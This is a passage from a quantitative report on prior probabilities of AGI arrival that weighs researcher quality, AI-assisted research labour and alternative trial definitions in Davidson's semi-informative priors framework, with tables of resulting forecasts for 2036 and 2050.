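It becomes more plausible once limits on headcount are included too. The formula uses only the growth rate of effective effort, so it gives the same result whether that growth slows because recruits get worse or because there are fewer of them. Headcount growth of 11% a year would multiply the workforce by 2.8 by 2036 and by 12 by 2050. Zeki counted roughly half a million authors and inventors outside China, and at that pace they would number 6.4 million by 2050. American researchers of every kind make up about 1.4% of the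 labour force. At that share, supplying 6.4 million researchers would take a labour force of roughly 460 million, well over twice that of the United States, even if every one of those researchers worked on AI.

AI can keep recruiting from neighbouring fields for a while, but those fields have a limited number of researchers. After that, growth depends on how many people universities train and how many of them are suited to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at frontier laboratories have doubled or tripled each year. This is weak evidence about the limit on worldwide growth, because a laboratory can triple its staff by hiring from universities and competitors without adding to the worldwide total.

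For 2036, then, a shortage of talent hardly matters to the forecast. For 2050 it could plausibly take two or three percentage points off.

### If AI systems add research labour

The opposite case starts from the possibility that AI systems do research themselves. Suppose that effective effort, counting people and AI systems together, grows by 50% a year from 2027. The field then completes 65.2 trials by 2036 and 198.9 by 2050:

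by 2036: 65.2/(299 + 173.5 + 65.2) = 65.2/537.7 ≈ 12.1%

by 2050: 198.9/(299 + 173.5 + 198.9) = 198.9/671.4 ≈ 29.6%

The second figure is above the 25.5% limit for constant growth from 1956, because the extra trials add no past failures. The first is just under its limit of 12.5%, which growth of 52% a year would reach.

Growth of 50% a year multiplies effort 58-fold by 2036 and nearly 17,000-fold by 2050. If the number of human researchers still grows by 11% a year, they supply only 5% of the effort in 2036, and total effort per person is about 20 times its 2026 level. That pace seems unlikely to last until 2050. *GATE*, Epoch AI's (2025) model of the economics of AI, includes adjustment costs for rapid increases in computing and other capital, and allows for limits on energy. These costs or limits could end the expansion.

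If effort grows by 50% a year for five years and then stays at its new level, 7.6 times that of 2026, the probability of AGI is 8.7% by 2036 and 12.6% by 2050. The 2050 figure is barely above the baseline because 11% annual growth would reach the same level of effort by the mid-2040s. If the 50% growth lasts until 2036 before effort levels off, the probability by 2050 is 18.8%.

| Effective effort after 2026 | Trials by 2036 | Trials by 2050 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2050 |
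|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at its 2026 level | 17.0 | 29.8 | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| Grows 5.5% a year | 20.6 | 42.9 | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| Grows 11% a year, but average ability falls 1.2% a year | 23.7 | 55.3 | 4.8% | 10.5% |
| Grows 11% a year (baseline) | 24.8 | 59.5 | 5.0% | 11.2% |
| Grows 50% a year to 2031, then stays level | 45.0 | 68.3 | 8.7% | 12.6% |
| Grows 50% a year to 2031, then 11% | 49.1 | 93.0 | 9.4% | 16.5% |
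| Grows 50% a year to 2036, then stays level | 65.2 | 109.3 | 12.1% | 18.8% |
| Grows 50% a year to 2050 | 65.2 | 198.9 | 12.1% | 29.6% |

A power λ applied to both AI and the comparison field cancels out when growth is constant, but not when growth changes. With λ = 1/2 on both sides, past trials stay at 173.5, but the total of square-rooted effort grows more slowly than the total of raw effort, so h is smaller and the total takes longer to catch up when growth accelerates. If the combined number of human and AI researchers grows by 50% a year, setting λ to 1/2 lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 12.1% to 9.1%, and by 2050 from 29.6% to 26.2%. Duplicated work deserves attention here because thousands of copies of one AI system are more likely than thousands of people to have the same idea.

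### What AI now contributes to research

Most of the evidence on whether quality-weighted effort is growing by anything close to 50% a year concerns how much more productive people become when they use AI. That evidence gives a level of productivity, not a growth rate, and a single jump in productivity raises the probability of AGI less than one might expect. If every AI researcher in the world became twice as productive at the start of 2027 and effort then resumed its 11% growth, the probability of AGI would be 7.2% by 2036 and 13.7% by 2050. A fourfold jump would give 9.6% and 16.1%. To match 50% growth, the multiplier on human effort must keep rising by 35% a year.

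Randomised experiments would be the best way to measure the multiplier, but they have not kept pace with AI tools. One in early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers slower. In a follow-up, the evaluation group METR (2026) measured a modest speedup but concluded that the results were unreliable. The true speedup is probably larger, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

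Surveys give larger numbers. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including researchers, academics, doctoral students and software engineers, how much more value they produced with AI. It asked about value instead of speed because AI also changes what people choose to do. Someone may spend an hour building an interactive chart that would once have taken days but isn't worth days of work. The answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents recalled a figure of 1.3 times for March 2025 and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. That is growth of 39% a year, which combined with 11% growth in headcount would give 54%, close to the case above. But this trend relies on respondents' memory of 2025 and their forecast for 2027, and few people can say accurately how much they would have achieved without a tool they use every day.

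The AI company Anthropic has reported the biggest gains. According to its paper *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of it. In a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with the latest model as without any AI. Anthropic says the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain, and it expects the true gain among the polled staff to be somewhat lower than fourfold.

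Code is only part of research, so writing eight times as much of it can't make a researcher eight times as productive. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate the gain in a researcher's total output. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, output more than doubles in every model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about quality.

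Another approach is to measure how fast the models improve. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attribute 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Their evidence is a benchmark index on which the recent rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR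 saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

In Jones's growth model, doubling the growth rate of cumulative effort doubles the growth rate of technology. If the whole field had sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic has, and stayed at that pace, each calendar year would contain 4.96 trials instead of 2.48. The probability of AGI would then be 9.5% by 2036 and 20.1% by 2050. With a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, it would be 6.8% and 15.0%. This calculation infers effort from progress, so, as with any weight based on results, easier problems could look like greater effort. It also assumes that one company's experience applies to the whole field.

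### Whether AI systems can choose experiments

Faster coding would eventually stop helping if people still had to decide what to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from coding, using eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. In each attempt, one participant proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed AI system wrote the code and ran the experiments, using up to 40 hours of time on a single chip. The participants were 20 models and 24 recruited experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The human standard for each task was the best expert attempt.

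The score is a ratio of computing time. If the best expert needs 20 hours to reach a result that a model reaches in 10, the model scores 2. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

That rate would mean a 16-fold rise each year, and putting it into the formula would be a mistake. Performance in the same runs rises much more slowly when Jaffe and Sherburn compare only the quality of the final results and ignore how soon the model reached them. It has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, or risen by 77% a year, with no sign of acceleration. The score also multiplies the value of experimental computing time, which is only one input to research.

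The tasks also favor the models because each has a fast and reliable measure of success, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld that measure in four of the tasks, the scores of the two models they tested fell by at least half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions.

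People are still better than AI systems at the separate skill of choosing which problems to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Anthropic also reports that people still set its research goals. A single quality weight poorly describes an AI system that runs a well-defined project better than an expert but is worse at choosing which project to run.

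### Weighting people, chips and AI labour by spending

Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to combine such different inputs. They treat research effort as the product of three things: human researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI systems that do research. Its growth rate is then a weighted average of the growth rates of all three, in which each weight is that input's share of spending:

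growth in effort = Σ (share of spending × growth of input)

The growth rates are continuous, as in the formula for future trials. Spending shares can serve as weights because a laboratory that wants the most research for its money will buy each input until the last dollar spent on any of them adds the same amount of research. If AI labour takes 20% of the budget, a 1% increase in AI labour therefore raises total effort by 0.2%. If a laboratory misjudges the value of its inputs, its spending shares will be misleading as weights, though they will still reflect what it believed the inputs were worth.

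The growth rate of effort depends on AI labour's share of spending as well as on how fast AI labour grows. If a field spends 80% of its budget on people and 20% on AI labour, leaving experiments aside, and the number of people grows by 11% a year while the quantity of AI labour grows fivefold a year, effort grows by e^(0.8 × 0.104 + 0.2 × 1.609) − 1, or 50% a year. If only 5% of spending goes to AI labour, the same fivefold growth gives about 20% a year, and the probability of AGI is then 6.5% by 2036 and 16.1% by 2050.

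Nobody outside the laboratories knows that share, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the proportion of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. That could mean a rise from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.001% to 0.1%, which would have very different consequences. Without better figures, Cunningham and colleagues assume that total effort at the frontier triples every year, in line with growth in staff and chips.

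Tripling is far too fast for the researcher-year prior, which covers the whole field. That growth also comes largely from chips. By one estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If people accounted for a third of spending and their number grew by 11% a year, while computing power accounted for two-thirds and tripled each year, effort would more than double every year, even with no AI systems counted as researchers.

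The comparison rate of 4.3% measures effort differently. It comes from Bloom's series, which divides all research spending by a wage, whether the money bought people or machines. Cunningham's measure can also start from total spending, but it divides by an index of all input prices, including the price of computing, which falls quickly while wages don't. If a forecaster used Cunningham's method for AI and Bloom's for a typical field, AI effort would appear to grow faster partly because the two methods adjust for prices differently.

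Different weighting methods can give very different weights to the same work. Jaffe and Sherburn report that an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an expert's cost $9,123 including salary. Weighted by results, the model's attempt counts for at least as much as the expert's. Dividing spending by a wage, as Bloom does, would count it as about a thirtieth of the expert's.

### Should a prior count AI labour?

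One reason to count AI labour is that a quality weight is supposed to reflect contribution, so giving zero weight to a system that designs and runs useful experiments would be arbitrary. Spending on AI labour is also a research input, and Davidson's isolated observer learns about research inputs each year. An observer who heard only about human researchers would underestimate how much research was being done.

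One objection is that the prior already accounts for the help AI tools give researchers. In Jones's equation, φ covers how past progress affects present researchers, including through better tools. Chemists gained from better instruments and engineers from computers, but a headcount of researchers doesn't include those gains. If AI tools make AI researchers more productive, that gain belongs in φ, and adding it to the number of researchers would count it twice.

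The objection is convincing for tools that help a person work, but less so for a system that does a researcher's whole job. It also assumes that φ is about as large in AI as in other fields, but in AI the product of the research speeds up further research. Cunningham and colleagues model this feedback separately from the ordinary effect of past ideas. They calculate that progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raised research productivity by 15%. Taking Anthropic's fourfold figure at face value and spreading it over the 16 points gained since February 2025 gives about 9% per point.

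That threshold matters for the prior because Davidson's reason for defining a trial as a 1% increase holds only while φ stays below 1. If a forecaster treats all of AI's help as a rise in φ, crossing Cunningham's threshold would mean that φ is no longer below 1. On Cunningham's rough estimate, this hasn't happened yet, though the paper suggests that the feedback is getting stronger.

The other objection is that counting AI labour brings in evidence about capabilities that the prior is meant to exclude. The number of human researchers is safe to include because we can count people without judging how capable AI is, but the quantity of AI labour means little without a judgement of its quality. Cunningham and colleagues make the adjustment for quality explicit by multiplying the computing power that runs AI researchers by a factor that rises with capability, so the quality weight is in effect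 a benchmark score. Older estimates imply that each point on the index is worth 16% to 35% more AI labour, so a 16-point rise makes the same computing power worth about 11 to 120 times as much.

Someone who raises the prior to 12.1% because AI models now beat experts at choosing experiments, and then raises it again because models that can do that must be close to AGI, has counted the same fact twice. Capability-based forecasting models are designed to use this kind of evidence. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into one such model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they describe this as a naive extrapolation.

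Davidson didn't fully separate the two kinds of evidence either. He notes that the higher of his two assumptions about future spending on computation is plausible only if earlier investment gives promising results. Any forecast of inputs a decade ahead depends at least a little on how well the technology will work. The dependence is nearly total for AI labour but weak for human headcount, because even a spectacular success can't produce trained researchers very quickly.

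By 2050, after 24 years of 50% growth, AI systems would be doing more than 99.9% of AI research, yet the formula would still give a 70% chance that AGI had not arrived. Both could be true if AI became superb at optimising measurable things and stayed poor at much else, a possibility that Cunningham and colleagues take seriously. But 70% is far too high when AI systems are doing nearly all AI research. The formula doesn't account for AI's share of the research, because it gives a unit of effort the same chance of success whether people or AI systems supply it.

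For these reasons, it is better to leave AI labour out of the baseline and to treat 12.1% by 2036 as the prior's probability if research effort grew that fast for ten years. A forecaster who includes AI labour can reduce these problems by counting only what laboratories have bought, at cost, and by making no further upward adjustment for the same gains in research productivity.

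## Other definitions of a trial and the combined forecast

So far, a trial has meant a 1% increase in cumulative effort, and several of the results depend on that definition. Davidson considered two other ways of turning researchers' work into trials and rejected both. He also gave the researcher-year version less than a third of the weight in his final forecast, which limits how much any quality weight can change that forecast.

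### One researcher-year as a trial

The simplest alternative counts each year of one person's work as a trial. A thousand people working for a year then have a thousand chances of producing AGI, however much research came before them.

A fair comparison needs the same starting chance of success as the baseline, which gives a typical field about a 25% chance in its first 100 years (100/399). One unit here is all the AI research done before 1956, or 96 researcher-years for a field of ten people. At the comparison growth rate of 4.3% a year, that total would gain 66.4 units in a century. With one virtual success, the chance of success within n units is n/(β + n), so a 25% chance requires β to be three times 66.4, or 199 units. This gives an even chance of AGI within about 19,000 researcher-years.

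At 11% growth, AI researchers add 1,487 units by the end of 2026, 4,224 by 2036 and 18,211 by 2050. The probabilities are

by 2036: (4,224 − 1,487)/(199 + 4,224) = 2,737/4,423 ≈ 62%

by 2050: (18,211 − 1,487)/(199 + 18,211) = 16,724/18,410 ≈ 91%

Now apply the square-root weight to AI alone, giving a researcher in 1956 a weight of one. The three totals shrink to 37.6, 64.0 and 134.0 units:

by 2036: (64.0 − 37.6)/(199 + 64.0) = 26.4/263 ≈ 10%

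by 2050: (134.0 − 37.6)/(199 + 134.0) = 96.4/333 ≈ 29%

In the baseline, the same weight lowers the 2036 figure from 5.0% to 3.1%, while here it lowers it by more than 50 percentage points. The exact figures depend on how the two fields are matched at the start. If they begin with equal numbers of researchers instead of equal totals of past work, a headcount gives 58% and 89%, and the square-root weight gives 8.5% and 25%.

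### Why weights matter so much more here

The number of 1% trials depends on the logarithm of cumulative effort, so halving the growth rate halves it, from 173.5 to 86.8 by the end of 2026. With researcher-years as trials, the same change cuts past effort by a factor of 40, from 1,487 units to 37.6, because compound growth over 70 years magnifies any difference in the rate.

Adjustments that cancel out in the baseline also change the forecast here. Giving both AI and the comparison field the square-root weight makes the probability by 2036 31%, half the headcount figure, whereas in the baseline applying the same power of headcount to both has no effect. Even a constant multiplier matters if it applies only to AI. Counting every AI researcher three times would raise the square-root result from 10% to 20%, because tripling the work triples the number of chances.

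A forecaster who used this definition would therefore need to know how good AI researchers are in absolute terms and to estimate the trend in their quality almost exactly.

Davidson thinks so. Besides his argument from the growth model for counting percentage increases, he objects that counting researcher-years puts almost all the probability within one or two orders of magnitude of effort, or about 20 years when effort grows exponentially. Nobody in 1956 knew enough about the difficulty of AGI to narrow its arrival to two decades. In the worked example, counting researcher-years from 1956 puts the middle half of the probability between 1997 and 2018. With 1% trials, the range is 1997 to 2318, if growth never slowed.

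His remaining objection is that repeated failure doesn't lower the forecast. With the number of researchers growing at 11% a year, each new year adds about a tenth of all the work ever done, so the chance of AGI in the next year rises towards 9.9% and stays there. Even after a thousand years of failure by an ever-growing field, the forecast for the following year would still be about 9.9%.

The absence of AGI so far also counts against the headcount version. In 1956, the headcount version would have implied an even chance of AGI by 2007 and an 88% chance (1,487/1,686) by the end of 2026, compared with 37% by the end of 2026 under the baseline. The absence of AGI is thus 5.4 times as likely under the baseline, and someone who started with equal confidence in the two would now give the headcount version a 16% probability.

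That failure is damaging, though an 88% forecast should fail about one time in eight. Even with a weight of only 16%, a 62% forecast would add almost ten percentage points and bring the mixture to 14% by 2036. The record also doesn't discredit the square-root version, which would have given AGI only a 16% chance by 2026. The case for setting this definition aside therefore has to rest mainly on Davidson's theoretical objections. I find the objection to the forecast's shape the most persuasive, since a prior meant to express deep uncertainty shouldn't be so confident about the scale of effort required.

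### A 1% increase in the number of researchers at work

Davidson's other rejected definition counts trials separately within each year. Each year has as many trials as the number of 1% increases it takes to get from one researcher to that year's headcount. Ten researchers give 231 trials in a year. The baseline growth rate implies 14,900 researchers in 2026, which gives 966 trials. Doubling the workforce always adds 70 trials to a year.

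This definition allows for diminishing returns among people who work at the same time, but not for ideas getting harder to find as the field ages. A field with a constant number of researchers would complete the same number of trials every year, whereas it would complete fewer each year if a trial were a 1% increase in cumulative effort. Davidson thinks the forecasts look plausible but the definition lacks a good theoretical basis, because he can't relate it simply to the growth model.

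This definition provides a useful check for this report's question. If AI and a typical field both start with ten people and the chance per trial is set as before, a headcount gives a 5.5% probability of AGI by 2036 and 13.0% by 2050. Applying the square-root weight to AI alone gives 3.2% and 7.8%. All four figures are close to those for the preferred definition. If headcount is raised to the same power for both AI and the typical field, the power cancels exactly, as it does in the baseline. A constant multiplier doesn't quite cancel, but tripling every AI researcher's weight raises the 2036 figure only from 5.5% to 5.8%.

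| One trial | Chance of AGI by end of 2026, seen from 1956 | Headcount: by 2036 / 2050 | Square root for AI alone: by 2036 / 2050 | Square root for both fields: by 2036 / 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% increase in cumulative effort (baseline) | 37% | 5.0% / 11.2% | 3.1% / 7.2% | 5.0% / 11.2% |
| 1% step in the number at work each year | 24% | 5.5% / 13.0% | 3.2% / 7.8% | 5.5% / 13.0% |
| One researcher-year | 88% | 62% / 91% | 10% / 29% | 31% / 62% |

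Davidson faults all three definitions because they leave out the evidence from fast growth in the number of researchers. Such growth is a sign that earlier work went well, since people join fields that are making progress.

### How quality weights compare with the other inputs

With 1% trials and steady growth, a quality weight that multiplies the growth ratio by c also multiplies both past and future trials by c. This changes the probability exactly as dividing β by c would. The square-root weight on AI alone halves every trial count, so it has the same effect as doubling β from 299 to 598, which lowers the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/599.

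Davidson's preferred range for that probability, 1/1000 to 1/100, is much wider. A quality weight would have to cut AI's growth ratio to 30% of its baseline value to match the lower end of the range, and triple it to match the upper end. Hardly any forecaster can choose between 1/300 and 1/600 on other grounds, and that uncertainty is already as large as the uncertainty from not knowing whether to apply the square root.

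*Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* also treats the historical comparisons behind the first-trial probability as the most important part of the method. However, it mistakenly gives Davidson's best guess for that probability as 4%, which is his calendar-year forecast for 2036. Entering 4% in the baseline calculation would raise the 2036 result from 5.0% to 11.2%.

The number of virtual successes requires a slightly different formula. With v virtual successes and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance that every trial between n₀ and n₁ fails is approximately

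[(vN + n₀)/(vN + n₁)]^v

With half a virtual success, vN is 150. The chance of failure from 2026 to 2036 is √(323.5/348.3), or 0.964, so the probability of AGI is 3.6%. As Davidson points out, this overstates the effect for anyone who chose the first-trial probability by asking how likely success was within a century. Half a virtual success lowers that likelihood, so they would have to raise the first-trial probability to compensate. Keeping the likelihood at 25% requires a first-trial probability of about 1/257, which raises the probability of AGI to 3.9%.

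| Change to the baseline | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 11.2% |
| First-trial probability of 1/1000 | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| First-trial probability of 1/100 | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| Half a virtual success | 3.6% | 8.1% |
| Start in 2000 | 6.4% | 14.1% |
| Half a virtual success and a start in 2000 | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Square-root weight for AI alone | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Ability falls 1.2% a year, AI alone corrected | 4.6% | 10.4% |

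Using half a virtual success nearly offsets starting in 2000, which supports Davidson's decision to treat the two as cancelling out. The severe quality adjustment has a somewhat larger effect than either change alone, and the adjustment based on measured ability has a much smaller one.

### Updating the weights in the combined forecast

Davidson's final forecast mixes several versions of the prior, which he calls update rules. He chose the initial weights by intuition, putting 30% on calendar years, 30% on researcher-years, 30% on computation and 10% on AGI being impossible. The computation share is split among three versions. The first, weighted 5%, derives its chance per trial from the researcher-year rule. The second, weighted 10%, assumes an even chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years. The third, weighted 15%, uses an estimate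 of all the computation in animal nervous systems during evolution.

The weights then change as AGI fails to arrive. Davidson multiplies each rule's starting weight by the probability of no AGI by the date in question under that rule, then rescales the products to add up to 100%. Under the researcher-year rule, the chance of no AGI by the end of 2026 was 63%, so the product is 0.30 × 0.63 = 0.19. Under the calendar-year rule it was 81%, so the product is 0.24. The product for the option that AGI is impossible stays at 0.10, since failure was certain on that view.

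He at first thought this step optional, but found that fixed weights lead to contradictions. For example, a button makes a sound on half of all presses according to one theory, and never does according to another. Alex gives each theory 50% and never changes those weights. He must then believe there is at least a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound. But he also gives each press a 25% chance of a sound, whatever happened before, so the chance of a sound within three presses is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, which is more than the 50% his first belief allows. To avoid this, Alex should become more confident in the silent theory after each silent press.

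Updating the combined forecast to the end of 2026 requires an assumption about how computation grows. This calculation uses Davidson's central assumption, in which the largest training run costs $1 billion by 2036 and computation becomes 100 times cheaper after 2020, with growth spread evenly over the period. The method gives a 7.4% chance of AGI by 2036 when applied to his own date, the end of 2020, compared with 7.3% in his footnote on these inputs.

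| Rule | Starting weight | Weight at end of 2026, headcount | Weight at end of 2026, square root for AI alone | AGI by 2036 under this rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 33.1% | 31.2% | 2.6% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 25.8% | 29.9% | 5.0%, or 3.1% with the square root |
| Computation, three rules together | 30% | 27.5% | 26.0% | 8.6% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 13.6% | 12.9% | 0% |
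| Combined forecast | | | | 4.5%, or 4.0% with the square root |

The square-root weight lowers the researcher-year rule's forecast by 1.9 percentage points but the combined forecast by only 0.5. The rule has 25.8% of the weight in the combined forecast, so its lower forecast accounts for 0.48 points of that drop. The other 0.05 points come from updating the weights. Slower growth means fewer failed trials, so the square-root version gave a higher probability to AGI not having arrived yet and keeps more of its weight after the update. Its 3.1% forecast is below the 4.4% average of the other rules, so the extra weight lowers the combined forecast.

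Davidson's path for computation dates from 2021, but a steeper one hardly changes the difference between using a headcount and using the square root. If the largest training run had grown 10,000-fold between 2020 and 2026 and did so again by 2036, the combined forecast would be 5.1% with a headcount and 4.6% with the square root, a difference of 0.6 points before rounding. The difference is larger by 2050, when the combined forecast on Davidson's path is 8.6% with a headcount and 7.5% with the square root. These 2050 figures assume that spending on computation is constant after 2036 and that the price of computation halves every two and a half years.

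The other inputs also affect the combined forecast. Using half a virtual success lowered Davidson's combined result for 2036 from 7.3% to 6.6%, while starting the calendar-year and researcher-year rules in 2000 raised it only to 7.4%. At that date, the square-root weight would have lowered it to 6.5%. The first-trial probability again produces the widest range of results. As of the end of 2026, setting it to 1/1000 in every rule that uses it gives a combined probability of 2.9% by 2036, and setting it to 1/100 gives 6.3%.

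### An indirect route through computation

Quality weights can also affect one of the computation rules. Davidson needed a way to convert research into computation, and defined a factor X for the purpose. One doubling of all researcher-years so far has the same chance of producing AGI as X doublings of the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. If technology depends on research R and computation C according to

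A = R^a × C^b

then one doubling of research multiplies A by 2^a and X doublings of computation multiply it by 2^(bX), so X equals a/b. (Davidson's footnote has this ratio upside down, but his calculations use X correctly.)

He estimated X from an OpenAI analysis of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Better algorithms had reduced the computation needed for a given score 44-fold in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. At 11% growth, cumulative research roughly doubled over those seven years, so one doubling of research had the same effect as 5.5 doublings of computation. He used 5, though he thought the estimate might be too low because researchers also contribute in other ways, such as discovering new architectures.

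A quality weight changes how many doublings of research produced the same 44-fold gain. Growth of 11% a year gives 1.05 doublings in seven years and an X of 5.2. If AI's effective effort grew at only 5.4% a year, as under the square-root weight, there were 0.53 doublings and X is 10.4. Each doubling of research then achieved twice as much, so a doubling of computation is worth half as much by comparison, and the number of computation trials halves. With the milder fall in ability of 1.2% a year, X rises only from 5.2 to 5.8.

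Raising X from 5 to 10 makes a large difference to this rule on its own. If the largest training run costs $100 million by 2036, Davidson's published probability of AGI by that year falls from 7.0% to 4.4%. If it costs $100 billion, the probability falls from 13% to 8.1%. But the rule began with just 5% of the weight, so raising X to 10 on top of the direct effect of the square root only lowers the combined forecast for 2036 from 4.0% to 3.9%. The other two computation rules rely on biological estimates and don't use X.

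The effect disappears if the comparison field also gets the square-root weight. X still doubles, but the typical field's effective growth halves, and the number of computation trials depends only on the product of X and the logarithm of that growth.

Davidson suggests that future work could define a trial as a 1% increase in L^a × C^(1−a), which combines research and computation. Quality weights would then have even less influence, because computation grows much faster than the workforce, by 87% a year on his central path. With both exponents equal to 1/2, applying the square root to AI researchers alone would reduce the number of trials a year by only 7%, compared with 50% in the baseline.
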